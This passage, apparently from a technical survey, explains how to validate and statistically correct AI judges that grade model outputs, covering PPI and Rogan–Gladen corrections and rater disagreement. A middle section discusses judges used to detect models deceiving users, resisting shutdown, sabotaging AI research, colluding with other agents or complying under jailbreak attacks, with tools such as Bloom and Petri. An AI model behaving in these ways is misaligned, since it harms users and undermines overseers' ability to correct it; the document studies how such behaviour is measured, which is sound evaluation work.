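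Suppose a judge grades 2,000 answers and passes 62%. The developer draws another 200 at random from the same source, and both people and the judge grade them. People pass 140. The judge passes 124, because it fails 28 right answers and passes 12 wrong ones. Its pass rate on these 200 answers is 8 points too low, so the developer adds 8 points to the 62% and estimates a true pass rate of 70%.

A more general version, called PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

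estimate = human rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

With λ = 1, this formula is the calculation above. The second term adjusts for chance in which answers were labelled. If the labelled answers happen to be better than the rest, the judge will usually pass more of them, and the formula lowers the human rate accordingly. Gao and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the judge is. Software normally chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval, and for a useless judge that λ is close to zero.

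Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Applied to this example, with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, their formulas give these estimates and 95% margins of error:

| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | ±2 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 70% | ±9.9 |
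| PPI with λ = 1 | 70% | ±6.5 |
| PPI++ with the best λ, 0.49 | 70% | ±5.3 |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval does not contain the true rate. Rogan–Gladen does worse than using the human labels alone. Only PPI++ improves on the human labels by adding the judge, and the improvement is equivalent to raising the number of human labels from 200 to about 282.

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples with randomly chosen labels, Rogan–Gladen is never more precise than PPI. They tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes, about 41 to 49 per pair, as labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 for PPI++. But an ordinary interval from that many human votes alone would be at most about 26 points wide, so the judges, which were weak (Youden's index between 0.14 and 0.46), seem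 to have added nothing.

Arawjo suggests a minimum standard based on the squared correlation between judge and human labels. By this standard, a judge is worth using once the value reaches about 0.4, at which point it increases the effective number of labels by roughly half, and is not worth using below 0.2. The squared correlation in the example above is 0.32.

PPI requires the developer to choose the labelled items at random from the material whose rate is being estimated. Items picked because they are especially interesting or difficult are unsuitable, as are labels left over from an older model. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions also assume that earlier results do not influence which items people label next, though some newer ones allow it. Arawjo advises against adjusting the judge's prompt using the same labelled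 items, since the judge's errors on them would then look too small, and recommends at least 30 labels per condition.

When Arawjo applied PPI to the student essays, the difference between topics disappeared (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays had human labels, the corrected test found a difference 5.0% of the time, the rate expected by chance. PPI can also uncover a real effect. In simulated data, a new writing style improved feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge tended to score longer text higher and gave the shorter new version 0.08 points less. With 15 human labels for each version, PPI estimated a gain of 1.43 points.

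Both corrections assume the human labels are correct. Two annotators separately read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, and one found defects in 15 while the other found them in 9. The target defect rate would therefore be 19% or 11%, depending on whose labels the correction used.

### One correction for two models

Labels are expensive, so a developer comparing two models may be tempted to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and use them for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead:

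| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's, with a Youden's index of 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The shared correction assumed the two indices were equal and more than doubled an error that was already in the wrong direction.

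PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. With a judge this poor, λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the labelled questions. Gemma may have done unusually well on those.

On maths questions, the judge's quality differed less between the two models, and the true lead was only 0.3 points. The judge alone put Gemma 4.6 points behind, and Rogan–Gladen with shared labels put it 8.9 points behind, both with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ gave −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true difference. Fiedler concludes that a small measured difference in judge quality does not by itself justify a shared correction, especially when two models are nearly tied.

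### Single verdicts after a correction

Correcting the total does not change the individual verdicts. When the true pass rate is 90%, the grader from the worked example fails 260 of 1,000 answers. Only 80 of those answers are wrong, so 69% of its rejections are mistakes. Rogan–Gladen corrects the reported pass rate from 74% to 90%, but a developer who discards the rejected answers still throws away 180 good ones.

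The base rate also affects how far a verdict can be trusted. If half of the answers were right, 80% of the same grader's rejections would be correct, compared with 31% here. A developer filtering training data or a teacher returning marks needs to know what share of rejections are correct in their own material.

### When only a rate is needed

Many decisions depend on a rate alone. Pinterest uses its judge's labels only to track how much violating content people see, never to remove a post or penalise a user, so a wrong verdict on one post harms nobody if the total is right. Earlier studies had been infrequent, but the judge made daily measurement possible at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Epidemiologists similarly argue that a test too unreliable to diagnose a patient can still be good enough for a survey estimating how common a disease is.

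Estimating an overall pass rate is also a good reason to use a pooled correlation. The precision that PPI++ gains from a judge depends on the correlation between judge and human labels across all the answers being counted, including any correlation that arises because the judge can tell easy prompts from hard ones. A judge that cannot tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better may therefore still reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate that rate.

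Ravikumar's reason for choosing a judge by its net error is sound for an uncorrected rate when the new material closely resembles the validation sample, but the errors that almost cancel on Amazon would no longer do so if the share of real titles changed a lot. A developer who collects human labels for a new random sample and corrects the rate with PPI does not need the errors to cancel, because PPI removes the net error whatever its size. The better judge is then the one whose verdicts correlate more strongly with the human labels, even if its raw total is further off.

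## Judges of harmful and misaligned behaviour

AI developers also use judges to look for harmful or misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving a user or resisting shutdown. Many of these judges give each conversation a score, and the developers report the fraction of conversations whose scores reach a threshold. Only errors that move a conversation across the threshold can change this fraction.

Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, tests models for a behaviour that a researcher describes. AI models invent test scenarios and play the user in conversations with the model under test. A judge reads each transcript and scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the model under test showed the behaviour. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

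Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand for Anthropic's *Bloom* and compared their labels with scores from 11 judge models. The Spearman correlation was highest for Claude Opus 4.1 (0.86) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75), and lower for other models, including GPT-5 (0.47) and GPT-OSS-120B (0.23). Gupta and colleagues think this is partly because they had refined the judge's prompts to fix the two Claude models' mistakes.

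Forty transcripts leave a lot of uncertainty. An approximate confidence interval for a Spearman correlation r uses

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

standard error of z = √((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3))

For r = 0.86 and n = 40, z is 1.29 and its standard error is 0.19. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.93.

### Scores near the threshold

Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the low and high ends of the scale. Gupta and colleagues consider this more important than agreement across the whole scale, because they use thresholds to decide whether a behaviour is present. That is reasonable if nearly all transcripts are clear cases. But an error that crosses the threshold, such as a 7 instead of a 6, changes the measured rate of the behaviour, even if it is smaller than an error that doesn't, such as a 3 instead of a 1.

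Here is an invented judge that handles clear cases well and borderline ones badly:

| Transcripts | Human scores | Judge's scores | On the correct side of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Borderline | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Clearly harmful | 9, 9, 10, 10 | 9, 10, 9, 10 | 4 of 4 |

The judge puts every borderline transcript on the wrong side of the threshold, but the Spearman correlation over all 12 transcripts is still 0.87. The judge's overall rate is also correct, at 50%, because the errors cancel. If a model produced only transcripts that people score 5 or 6, its true rate would be 0% and this judge would report 100%.

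A more ordinary judge can also go badly wrong. Suppose human scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10 and the judge's errors follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.86 then implies errors with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the judge rounds to whole scores, these are the rates it would report for two models:

| Human scores of 100 transcripts | True rate | Expected reported rate |
|---|---|---|
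| 90 score 2, 10 score 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 90 score 6, 10 score 7 | 10% | 41% |

The judge and the true rate are the same in both rows. The second model just has many more transcripts near the threshold.

Gupta and colleagues grouped scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). The high group starts at the threshold, so good agreement there is evidence that most transcripts the judge counts belong in the count. It is weaker evidence about the transcripts the judge leaves out. They also examined the few major disagreements, where one side scored a transcript low and the other high, and found no systematic error. A 6 from the judge and a 7 from a person would not be a major disagreement, but it would change the rate.

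Even if the 40 transcripts were evenly spread, only about 16 would score from 5 to 8. If the judge put 13 of those on the correct side of the threshold, the 95% interval for its accuracy in that range would run from about 54% to 96%.

Errors near the threshold matter more when models have similar rates. Bloom's published rates for delusional sycophancy, which means encouraging a user's delusions, are 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such errors are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. But most GPT models score between 53% and 61% on self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour oneself when acting as a neutral judge, so a modest number of transcripts on the wrong side of the threshold could change their order.

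Borderline transcripts also come from unstable scenarios. When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, the scenarios with middling average scores varied most from run to run.

### Transcripts chosen for their spread

Gupta and colleagues chose the 40 transcripts from across the range of behaviour scores rather than at random. This makes sense because a random sample might contain hardly any examples of the behaviour, but it is also range enhancement. On a model that rarely misbehaves, where the human scores might have a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2.9, the ordinary judge above would have a correlation of about 0.51 instead of 0.86.

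A deliberately wide sample does not guarantee a high correlation. *Colosseum* (2026) tested a judge of collusion between AI agents on 36 transcripts, chosen so that the judge had provisionally scored equal numbers low, medium and high. Its Kendall's τ with the median of three human ratings was 0.67 under the simplest rubric, but only 0.37 and 0.42 under two more detailed ones. (τ is usually lower than a Spearman correlation on the same data.) On the middle rubric, the average τ between one person's ratings and those of the other two was 0.66, compared with 0.42 for the judge. On the most detailed rubric, the judge did slightly better than a person, at 0.57 against 0.53. Gupta and colleagues do not report agreement between people, so it is unclear how close 0.86 is to human performance.

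They also tested Bloom by instructing models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering the user. Bloom reported clearly higher rates for the altered models on nine of the ten. On the tenth, self-promotion, the unaltered model turned out to show the behaviour about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect large differences between models. An earlier Anthropic project, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, had a similar agent that succeeded in 88% of runs. Its failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours.

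### Later checks on Petri

Petri, Anthropic's companion to Bloom, explores a model's behaviour more broadly and also uses a judge to score transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used three models from different companies to score each transcript but reports no comparison with human scores.

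*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with a human rater on one measure, how openly a tested model said that it was being tested. One researcher scored 65 transcripts from 1 to 10. The best single judge, Claude Opus 5, had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with those scores and an average error of 1.6 points, while an older judge, GPT-5.4, had a correlation of only 0.25. The better judges separated clear cases well, but they could be wrong by several points on transcripts in between.

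Ahlqvist and colleagues started with 352 transcripts and kept only those that at least one judge had flagged. This removed most of the obvious negatives, making the sample harder than Bloom's in that respect. A correlation of 0.82 on this sample may therefore be more impressive than 0.86 on one chosen for its spread. However, the researcher could see the judges' scores and explanations while rating, which may have increased agreement. The sample also excluded any case that every judge missed.

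The check also exposed a fault in Petri's default judge, which scores about 40 kinds of behaviour at once. When Opus 5 was the judge, the scores for this measure were about 1 point too low on average, and scoring the measure separately almost removed the error. Ahlqvist and colleagues still used the default judge for their overall score of concerning behaviour, which summarises the others, but did not compare that score with human ratings.

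Two capable judges can also disagree about whether a behaviour occurs. One of Petri's scores covers models that put a user's wishes above their standing instructions. With a threshold of 5, Opus 5 would report no cases in one set of transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8, because it never gave a score above 4, while GPT-5.6 Sol would report 17.

### When the material changes

A judge validated on one kind of output may do worse on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with four open-weight models' responses to 100 harmful requests. The researchers sent the requests directly and through four published attack methods, which try to get a model to comply. People labelled 6,642 responses as harmful or harmless, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four specialised safety judges.

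They balanced harmful and harmless responses for each combination of attack and model, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. On direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful response from Llama above a random harmless one, depending on the attack. This measure does not depend on a threshold, so choosing a different one could not improve it.

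Accuracy also varied between types of harm and between individual requests. On the 41 requests that the judges handled best, their average accuracy was 70%, compared with under 60% on all 100. The researchers offer these 41 as a more reliable benchmark. It should give steadier comparisons between attacks, but it does not measure a model's safety on the other 59.

The study concludes that judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip in this setting. That conclusion depends heavily on which responses people labelled. They labelled only those that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because most of the others were plain refusals. Since StrongREJECT had flagged every response in the balanced set, it would score exactly 50% on that set, however good it was overall. Any judge that tends to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT would also score closer to 50%.

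Most responses in an ordinary sample are easy to judge, so the high agreement in earlier validation studies and the near-chance accuracy here can both be correct.

The flagged responses still matter because researchers count them as successful attacks. People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses, or about 22%, to be harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were correct. This correction leaves out harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, because people labelled only flagged responses. The four judges are older and smaller than the models that now run Petri, so newer judges may do better.

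Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. High agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports agreement of 0.63 to 0.75 between three judges of misaligned behaviour, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but this does not show how well any of them would agree with human raters. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* notes that most of the evaluators in Anthropic's assessment of that model come from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

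### A change of style alone

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had earlier shown that a judge can perform worse when a response's style changes but its content stays the same. They had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in three styles. People labelled the new versions and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time.

The largest change was in the HarmBench judge, with one of the styles:

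| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses missed | 12% | 36% |
| Harmless responses flagged | 22% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 75% |

The judge missed 12 more of the 50 harmful responses but wrongly flagged four fewer harmless ones, so its accuracy fell by only 8 points. A developer who watched accuracy alone would underestimate the problem. The share of responses the judge flagged fell from 55% to 39%, although 50% were harmful both times, so the same content would look much safer in the new style.

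The effect varied between judges. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12% with the same style, while LLaMA Guard's fell from 4% to 2%. There were 50 harmful responses, so each one accounts for 2 percentage points, and the smaller changes are weak evidence of an effect.

### Rare and borderline cases

These cases affect safety tests disproportionately. As models improve, clear failures become rare, and a decision about whether a model is safe enough comes to depend on a few flagged transcripts and a larger number of doubtful ones. Developers also use the judge on outputs from new models and new attacks, which may differ from anything in the validation sample.

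A small random sample will contain few examples of a rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts, a random sample of 40 transcripts will contain no examples about 67% of the time.

*MUSE* (2026) shows that the overall figure can differ greatly from the relevant one. Its judge sorts responses to harmful requests into five levels, from refusal to full compliance. The researchers oversampled compliant responses for their human check, then reweighted the results to match the ordinary mix. The judge's accuracy at recognising full compliance was 98%, but only 58% of the responses it labelled as full compliance were correctly labelled. Both figures can be right because full compliance is rare in the ordinary mix, as is the rule-breaking content that Pinterest measures.

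Most of the uncertainty was between full and partial compliance, where people also disagreed (kappa was 0.56 between two annotators). Counting partial compliance can change the result substantially. In one set of tests, Gemini 3 Flash complied fully in 27% of attempts and at least partly in 83%.

Recalculating results at several thresholds is one way to expose this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that counts a response as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100, and checks whether models keep the same order at cutoffs from 10 to 50. A stable order would support a ranking of the models, but their misalignment rates could still change a lot with the cutoff.

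Borderline cases can be hard for a judge even when people find them clear. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), trained annotators applied a three-level rubric to 50 responses and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.95). The judge's kappa with the human majority was 0.71, and it agreed less on questions that lacked the information for a definite answer. It tended to reward answers that added caveats but still reached a firm conclusion, where people thought the model should have asked for clarification or declined to answer.

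Judges sometimes agree well with humans even on the rarer outcomes. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a judge with one human annotator on 185 responses in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two. The sample included extra unsafe responses, and the annotator could not see the judge's labels. Kappa for unsafe compliance was 0.86.

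## Averaged human ratings and items on which people disagree

A judge's agreement with one annotator depends on that person's errors and preferences as well as on the judge. Researchers therefore often collect several ratings of each item and compare the judge with the average, median or majority label. Combining ratings reduces the noise in the human label, which raises the judge's score. Comparing that score with the agreement between two individual people is unfair, because each person was compared with only one other person's noisier ratings.

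Suppose each person's rating is an opinion that all raters share plus an independent error. Let R be the correlation between two people's ratings and r the judge's correlation with one person. If single ratings have a variance of 1, the shared opinion accounts for R of it and the errors for 1 − R. Averaging k ratings leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the errors by k, so the judge's correlation with the average is

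r(k) = r / √(R + (1 − R) / k)

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) give an example in which averaging reverses the result. They compared five judges with people on 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer. On task quality, the correlation was 0.474 between two people and 0.418 between a judge and one person. Between a judge and the average of the three people it was 0.519, which makes the judges look better than people. The formula predicts exactly 0.519 from the other two correlations.

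To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two. They report the results as angles, whose cosines are the correlations in the last two columns:

| Rubric | Two people | Judge and one person | Judge and average of two | Person and average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
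| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The judges did almost as well as people on task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify, but much worse than people on the other two rubrics.

Averaging the ratings of several AI judges can also raise their correlation with human ratings. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation between two judges was 0.356, almost the same as between two people. By the same algebra, the average of all five judges should have a correlation of about 0.30 with one person, up from 0.207 for a single judge. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 0.35, because averaging does not remove the biases they share.

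### Agreeing with the majority

The same effect occurs with majority votes. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 people compared arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person saw 10 pairs from a pool of 50 and had to pick one argument from each. The judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with the majority on 72% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time.

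Most of that 16-point difference could come from the majority vote. If 67% of people preferred the same argument in every pair, two people would agree 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time, but each would agree with the majority 67% of the time. That is about the highest rate of agreement with the majority possible when two people agree 56% of the time. If opinion was lopsided on some pairs and evenly split on others, a typical person agreed with the majority less often. The judge's lead over a typical person was therefore at least 5 points, but with only 50 pairs, the 95% interval for the judge's 72% agreement with the majority runs from about 58% to 83%.

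Bamberger and colleagues also left out one participant at a time and measured how well that person and the judge each agreed with everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the person 84% of the time. This is evidence that it predicts the majority's choice better than most individuals do, which is the right skill for predicting what will persuade a large audience. It doesn't mean that the judge is better at recognizing a good argument, since individual people have unusual tastes and a judge without any would do well on this test for that reason alone.

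### Correcting for rater noise

Researchers can also remove the effect of rater noise by calculation. The reliability of an average of k ratings is

R(k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Even a judge whose scores perfectly matched the raters' shared opinion would have a correlation of only √R(k) with their average. Dividing a judge's correlation by √R(k) therefore estimates its correlation with the average of an unlimited number of similar raters. This correction removes the advantage of a larger panel. On Mukherjee and colleagues' task quality rubric, it gives 0.61 from both the judge's correlation of 0.418 with one person and its correlation of 0.519 with the average of three.

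The words "similar raters" matter, as Narayanan found by comparing one judge with two panels. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each of the 1,600 news summaries in the SummEval dataset from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The judge was the largest of six Qwen2.5 models that Narayanan tested. These are the correlations:

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
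|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would probably call this judge useful based on the expert ratings alone, but worthless based on the crowd ratings alone. Yet the crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well, so they were not guessing. On coherence, their average had a reliability of 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79. Correcting for noise raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowd at 0.03. The correction only adjusts for errors that differ between raters. If a whole panel consistently rates something other than what the developer cares about, the correction treats that as reliable signal.

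A better judge would not have closed the gap. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.55 for the largest, but the average correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

Narayanan also found that differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the expert ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd ratings, which is what chance alone would produce. The crowd ratings therefore can't be used to rank these systems, however reliable they are.

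It is unclear what the crowdworkers were agreeing about. The choice of article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in their ratings, including about 6 points expected by chance, and summary length explained almost none. Narayanan leaves the cause open. One possibility is that crowd ratings were attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles. This would preserve the agreement between crowdworkers and the differences between articles but remove any relation between the crowd ratings and the systems or expert ratings. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

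The experts rated everything twice, and in the second round they could see each other's first scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (a relative of kappa that works with any number of raters), rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The reliability formula assumes that raters make independent errors, so if one expert adopted another's mistake, the formula would count it as shared opinion.

Pooling the two panels would hide the conflict between them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) estimates the overall quality of each SummEval summary from human ratings and again from the ratings of seven open-weight judges. With the same judge ratings, the rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.41 when the human ratings came from all eight raters and 0.69 when they came only from the experts.

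Narayanan's data cannot show that the experts are right. Experts are the natural choice for checking whether a summary is faithful to the article, but a publisher that wants to know what ordinary readers think has reason to ask them instead. Narayanan tested one dataset, one prompt and one family of judges, partly because very few datasets publish separate ratings from two panels on the same items.

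### Sorting items by disagreement

People disagree about some items much more than others, and a judge's overall score combines both kinds of item. Elangovan and colleagues (2025) proposed reporting agreement separately for items with high and low human consensus. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), Elangovan and colleagues also found that on disputed items a judge can agree with the majority label more closely than people agree with one another.

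Unlike grouping by quality gap or by verified answers, this needs nothing beyond the human ratings. But it creates an artifact of its own. Take three equally good raters, A, B and C, who each give the right yes-or-no label 80% of the time, independently of one another. Sort the items by whether A and B agree:

| Items | Share of items | A agrees with B | C agrees with A or B, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
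| A and B gave the same label | 68% | 100% | 76% |
| A and B gave different labels | 32% | 0% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 68% | 68% |

Where A and B differ, C must match exactly one of them, so C's agreement is 50% regardless of how good C is. All three raters are identical, but if C were an AI judge, a researcher might conclude that it was worse than people on clear items and better on contested ones. These apparent differences arise because A's and B's ratings were used both to sort the items and to measure human agreement.

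He and colleagues looked for this problem in three datasets from software engineering. In one, people rated summaries of computer code. In another, they rated how well developers' commit messages, the short notes that accompany a change to a program, explained what had changed and why. In the third, they rated how readable pieces of code were. The researchers sorted the items into strata of high, partial and low agreement and calculated three gaps, all using Krippendorff's α:

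raw gap = agreement among people − judge's agreement with the median human rating

matched gap = one person's agreement with the median of the others − judge's agreement with the median human rating

pairwise gap = average agreement between two people − average agreement between the judge and one person

The matched gap was computed by holding out each person in turn. A positive gap means people did better than the judge. The raw gap has the flaw that Mukherjee and colleagues identified, since it compares only the judge with the smoother target.

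These are the results for GPT-4 on how well 400 commit messages explained why a change was made. Six people had rated each message.

| Agreement among people | Messages | Raw gap | Matched gap | Pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (all the same) | 85 | +0.42 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| Partial (one point apart) | 115 | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Low (two or more points apart) | 200 | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
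| All | 400 | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 |

By the raw gap, GPT-4 did much better than people on the contested messages and slightly better overall. Most of its lead on the contested messages came from comparing it with the median rating. GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, while individual people's agreement with each other was 0.40. But a held-out person's agreement with the median of the other five was 0.57. The remaining gap of −0.06 was not statistically significant, although the pairwise gap of −0.07 was.

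Both of those gaps are still affected by sorting the messages by the same ratings used in the comparison. He and colleagues therefore divided the six raters into two groups of three, used one group to find the contested messages and the other to compare GPT-4 with people, and averaged the results over all 20 possible splits. The matched gap was −0.03. In another check, the held-out person had no part in sorting the messages, and GPT-4 and that person were compared with the same median. The gap was +0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.12. On contested messages, GPT-4 and a typical person seem to have been about equally close to the other raters.

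Sorting also distorts the other end of the scale. Agreement among people in the high stratum is exactly 1.00 because the stratum includes only messages on which they all agreed. Agreement fell to 0.76 when the sorting excluded the held-out person's rating. GPT-4 was still significantly worse than people on these messages, but the gap was smaller than the one in the table.

### Results by stratum

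The matched gaps for some of the other ratings follow the same pattern, with one exception. GPT-4-turbo judged the code summaries and Mistral Large judged readability.

| Rating | High | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of code summaries, Java | +0.37 | +0.09 | −0.43 |
| Content of code summaries, Python | +0.32 | +0.01 | −0.43 |
| Commit messages, what changed | +0.13 | +0.28 | +0.20 |
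| Code readability | +0.27 | +0.06 | −0.48 |

On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had a large and significant lead even after matching. Only three people had rated each summary, too few to split into two groups, so He and colleagues treated each rater in turn as the judge and used disagreement between the other two to pick the contested summaries. The rater treated as the judge appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead was only 0.26 and 0.30, smaller than the lead an ordinary rater gets just from how the summaries are sorted.

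People were significantly ahead of the judge in every stratum on what a commit message said had changed. The artifact favours the judge on contested items, so a gap of +0.20 on those items is good evidence that the judge really does fall short. The gap of −0.48 for readability is very weak evidence because it comes from nine pieces of code.

Readability also has the clearest example of a judge gaining from a large panel. Nine students rated each piece of code, and their agreement with one another was only 0.23. Mistral Large's agreement with their median was 0.28, while a held-out student's agreement with the median of the other eight was 0.40. The matched human-minus-judge gap was therefore +0.12, which was not significant. The raw gap was −0.05, slightly in the judge's favor. It is 0.17 lower because it compares students with one another's individual ratings, which are noisier than the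 median used for the judge.

The size of each stratum depends on the panel as well as the items. If every rater independently gives an item its usual score 80% of the time, three raters will all give that score 51% of the time, six raters 26% and nine raters 13%. He et al. set different cutoffs for each dataset for this reason, so their strata are not directly comparable. In ratings of the reason behind a change, half of the commit messages were in the low stratum, compared with 3% to 12% of code summaries. This difference doesn't establish that commit messages are more ambiguous.

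He and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same data, and these newer judges did not consistently improve on the older ones. However, the older judges had an advantage. The original studies had used these same human ratings to pick their judges and prompts from several candidates, and the newer models had to use those prompts.

Skewed scores are another explanation for some of the newer judges' worst results. When all six people gave the same score for why a change was made, Claude Opus 4.8's agreement with them was −0.03, compared with 0.63 on the partial stratum. He et al. attribute the low values in the high stratum to this skew, which can bring α close to zero, as it can with kappa.

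### Weighting items by agreement

Instead of sorting items into strata, a study can give more weight to those on which people agree. He and colleagues propose a score called Human-Ceiling Agreement, or HCA. For each item, let C be the average distance between two people's ratings, D the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's, and D₀ the same distance for a program that draws random scores in the proportions people used. The weight w is D₀ − C, or zero if that is negative, and

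HCA = Σ w(D₀ − D) / Σ w(D₀ − C)

A judge's HCA is about 0 if it does no better than the random program, and 1 if it is as close to people as they are to each other. Suppose people use all five points of a scale equally often. An item that three people score 5, 5 and 5 then has a weight of 2, and one they score 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67. An item scored 1, 3 and 5 has no weight, because the people disagree more than random scores would. For the commit messages, the contested half has only 17% of the weight in the ratings of how well they explain why a change was made, and GPT-4 has an HCA of 0.87.

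A judge can have an HCA below 1 even if it is as good as a person, because the same ratings determine both the weights and the human distance. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time about yes-or-no labels, half of which are yes. Only items on which all three agree get any weight, and the distance between people on those items is always zero. A fourth, equally accurate rater would have an HCA of 0.58. The distortion shrinks with larger panels, but the code summaries had only three raters. HCA is safer for comparing judges with each other than for comparing them with people.

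### Items that are hard for people and items that are hard for judges

Splitting items by human disagreement would be a good way to find a judge's weak spots if the same items were hard for both. Cong and colleagues tested this on SummEval with 17 open-weight judges. They first fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater and how hard it is to earn high marks on that dimension. For moving from one score c to the next, it sets

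log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = summary quality − rater strictness − dimension strictness − threshold for that step

They fitted it separately to the people's ratings and to the judges' ratings. They measured how hard an item is by the average distance between its actual and predicted ratings. An item is one summary on one of the four dimensions.

Over all 1,600 summaries, the judges' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the human estimates. For hardness, over 6,400 items, the correlation was only 0.09. If an item counts as hard when its hardness is above its group's median, 23% of items were easy for people and hard for the judges. That share would have been 25% if hardness for people and hardness for the judges were unrelated.

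The type of rating made a large difference. Consistency, which means that the article supports what the summary says, was hard for the judges on 75% of summaries and for people on 51%. Coherence was hard for the judges on 35% and for people on 57%. Checking a summary against an article may take a model a lot of work, while people may have more varied ideas of what makes a text coherent.

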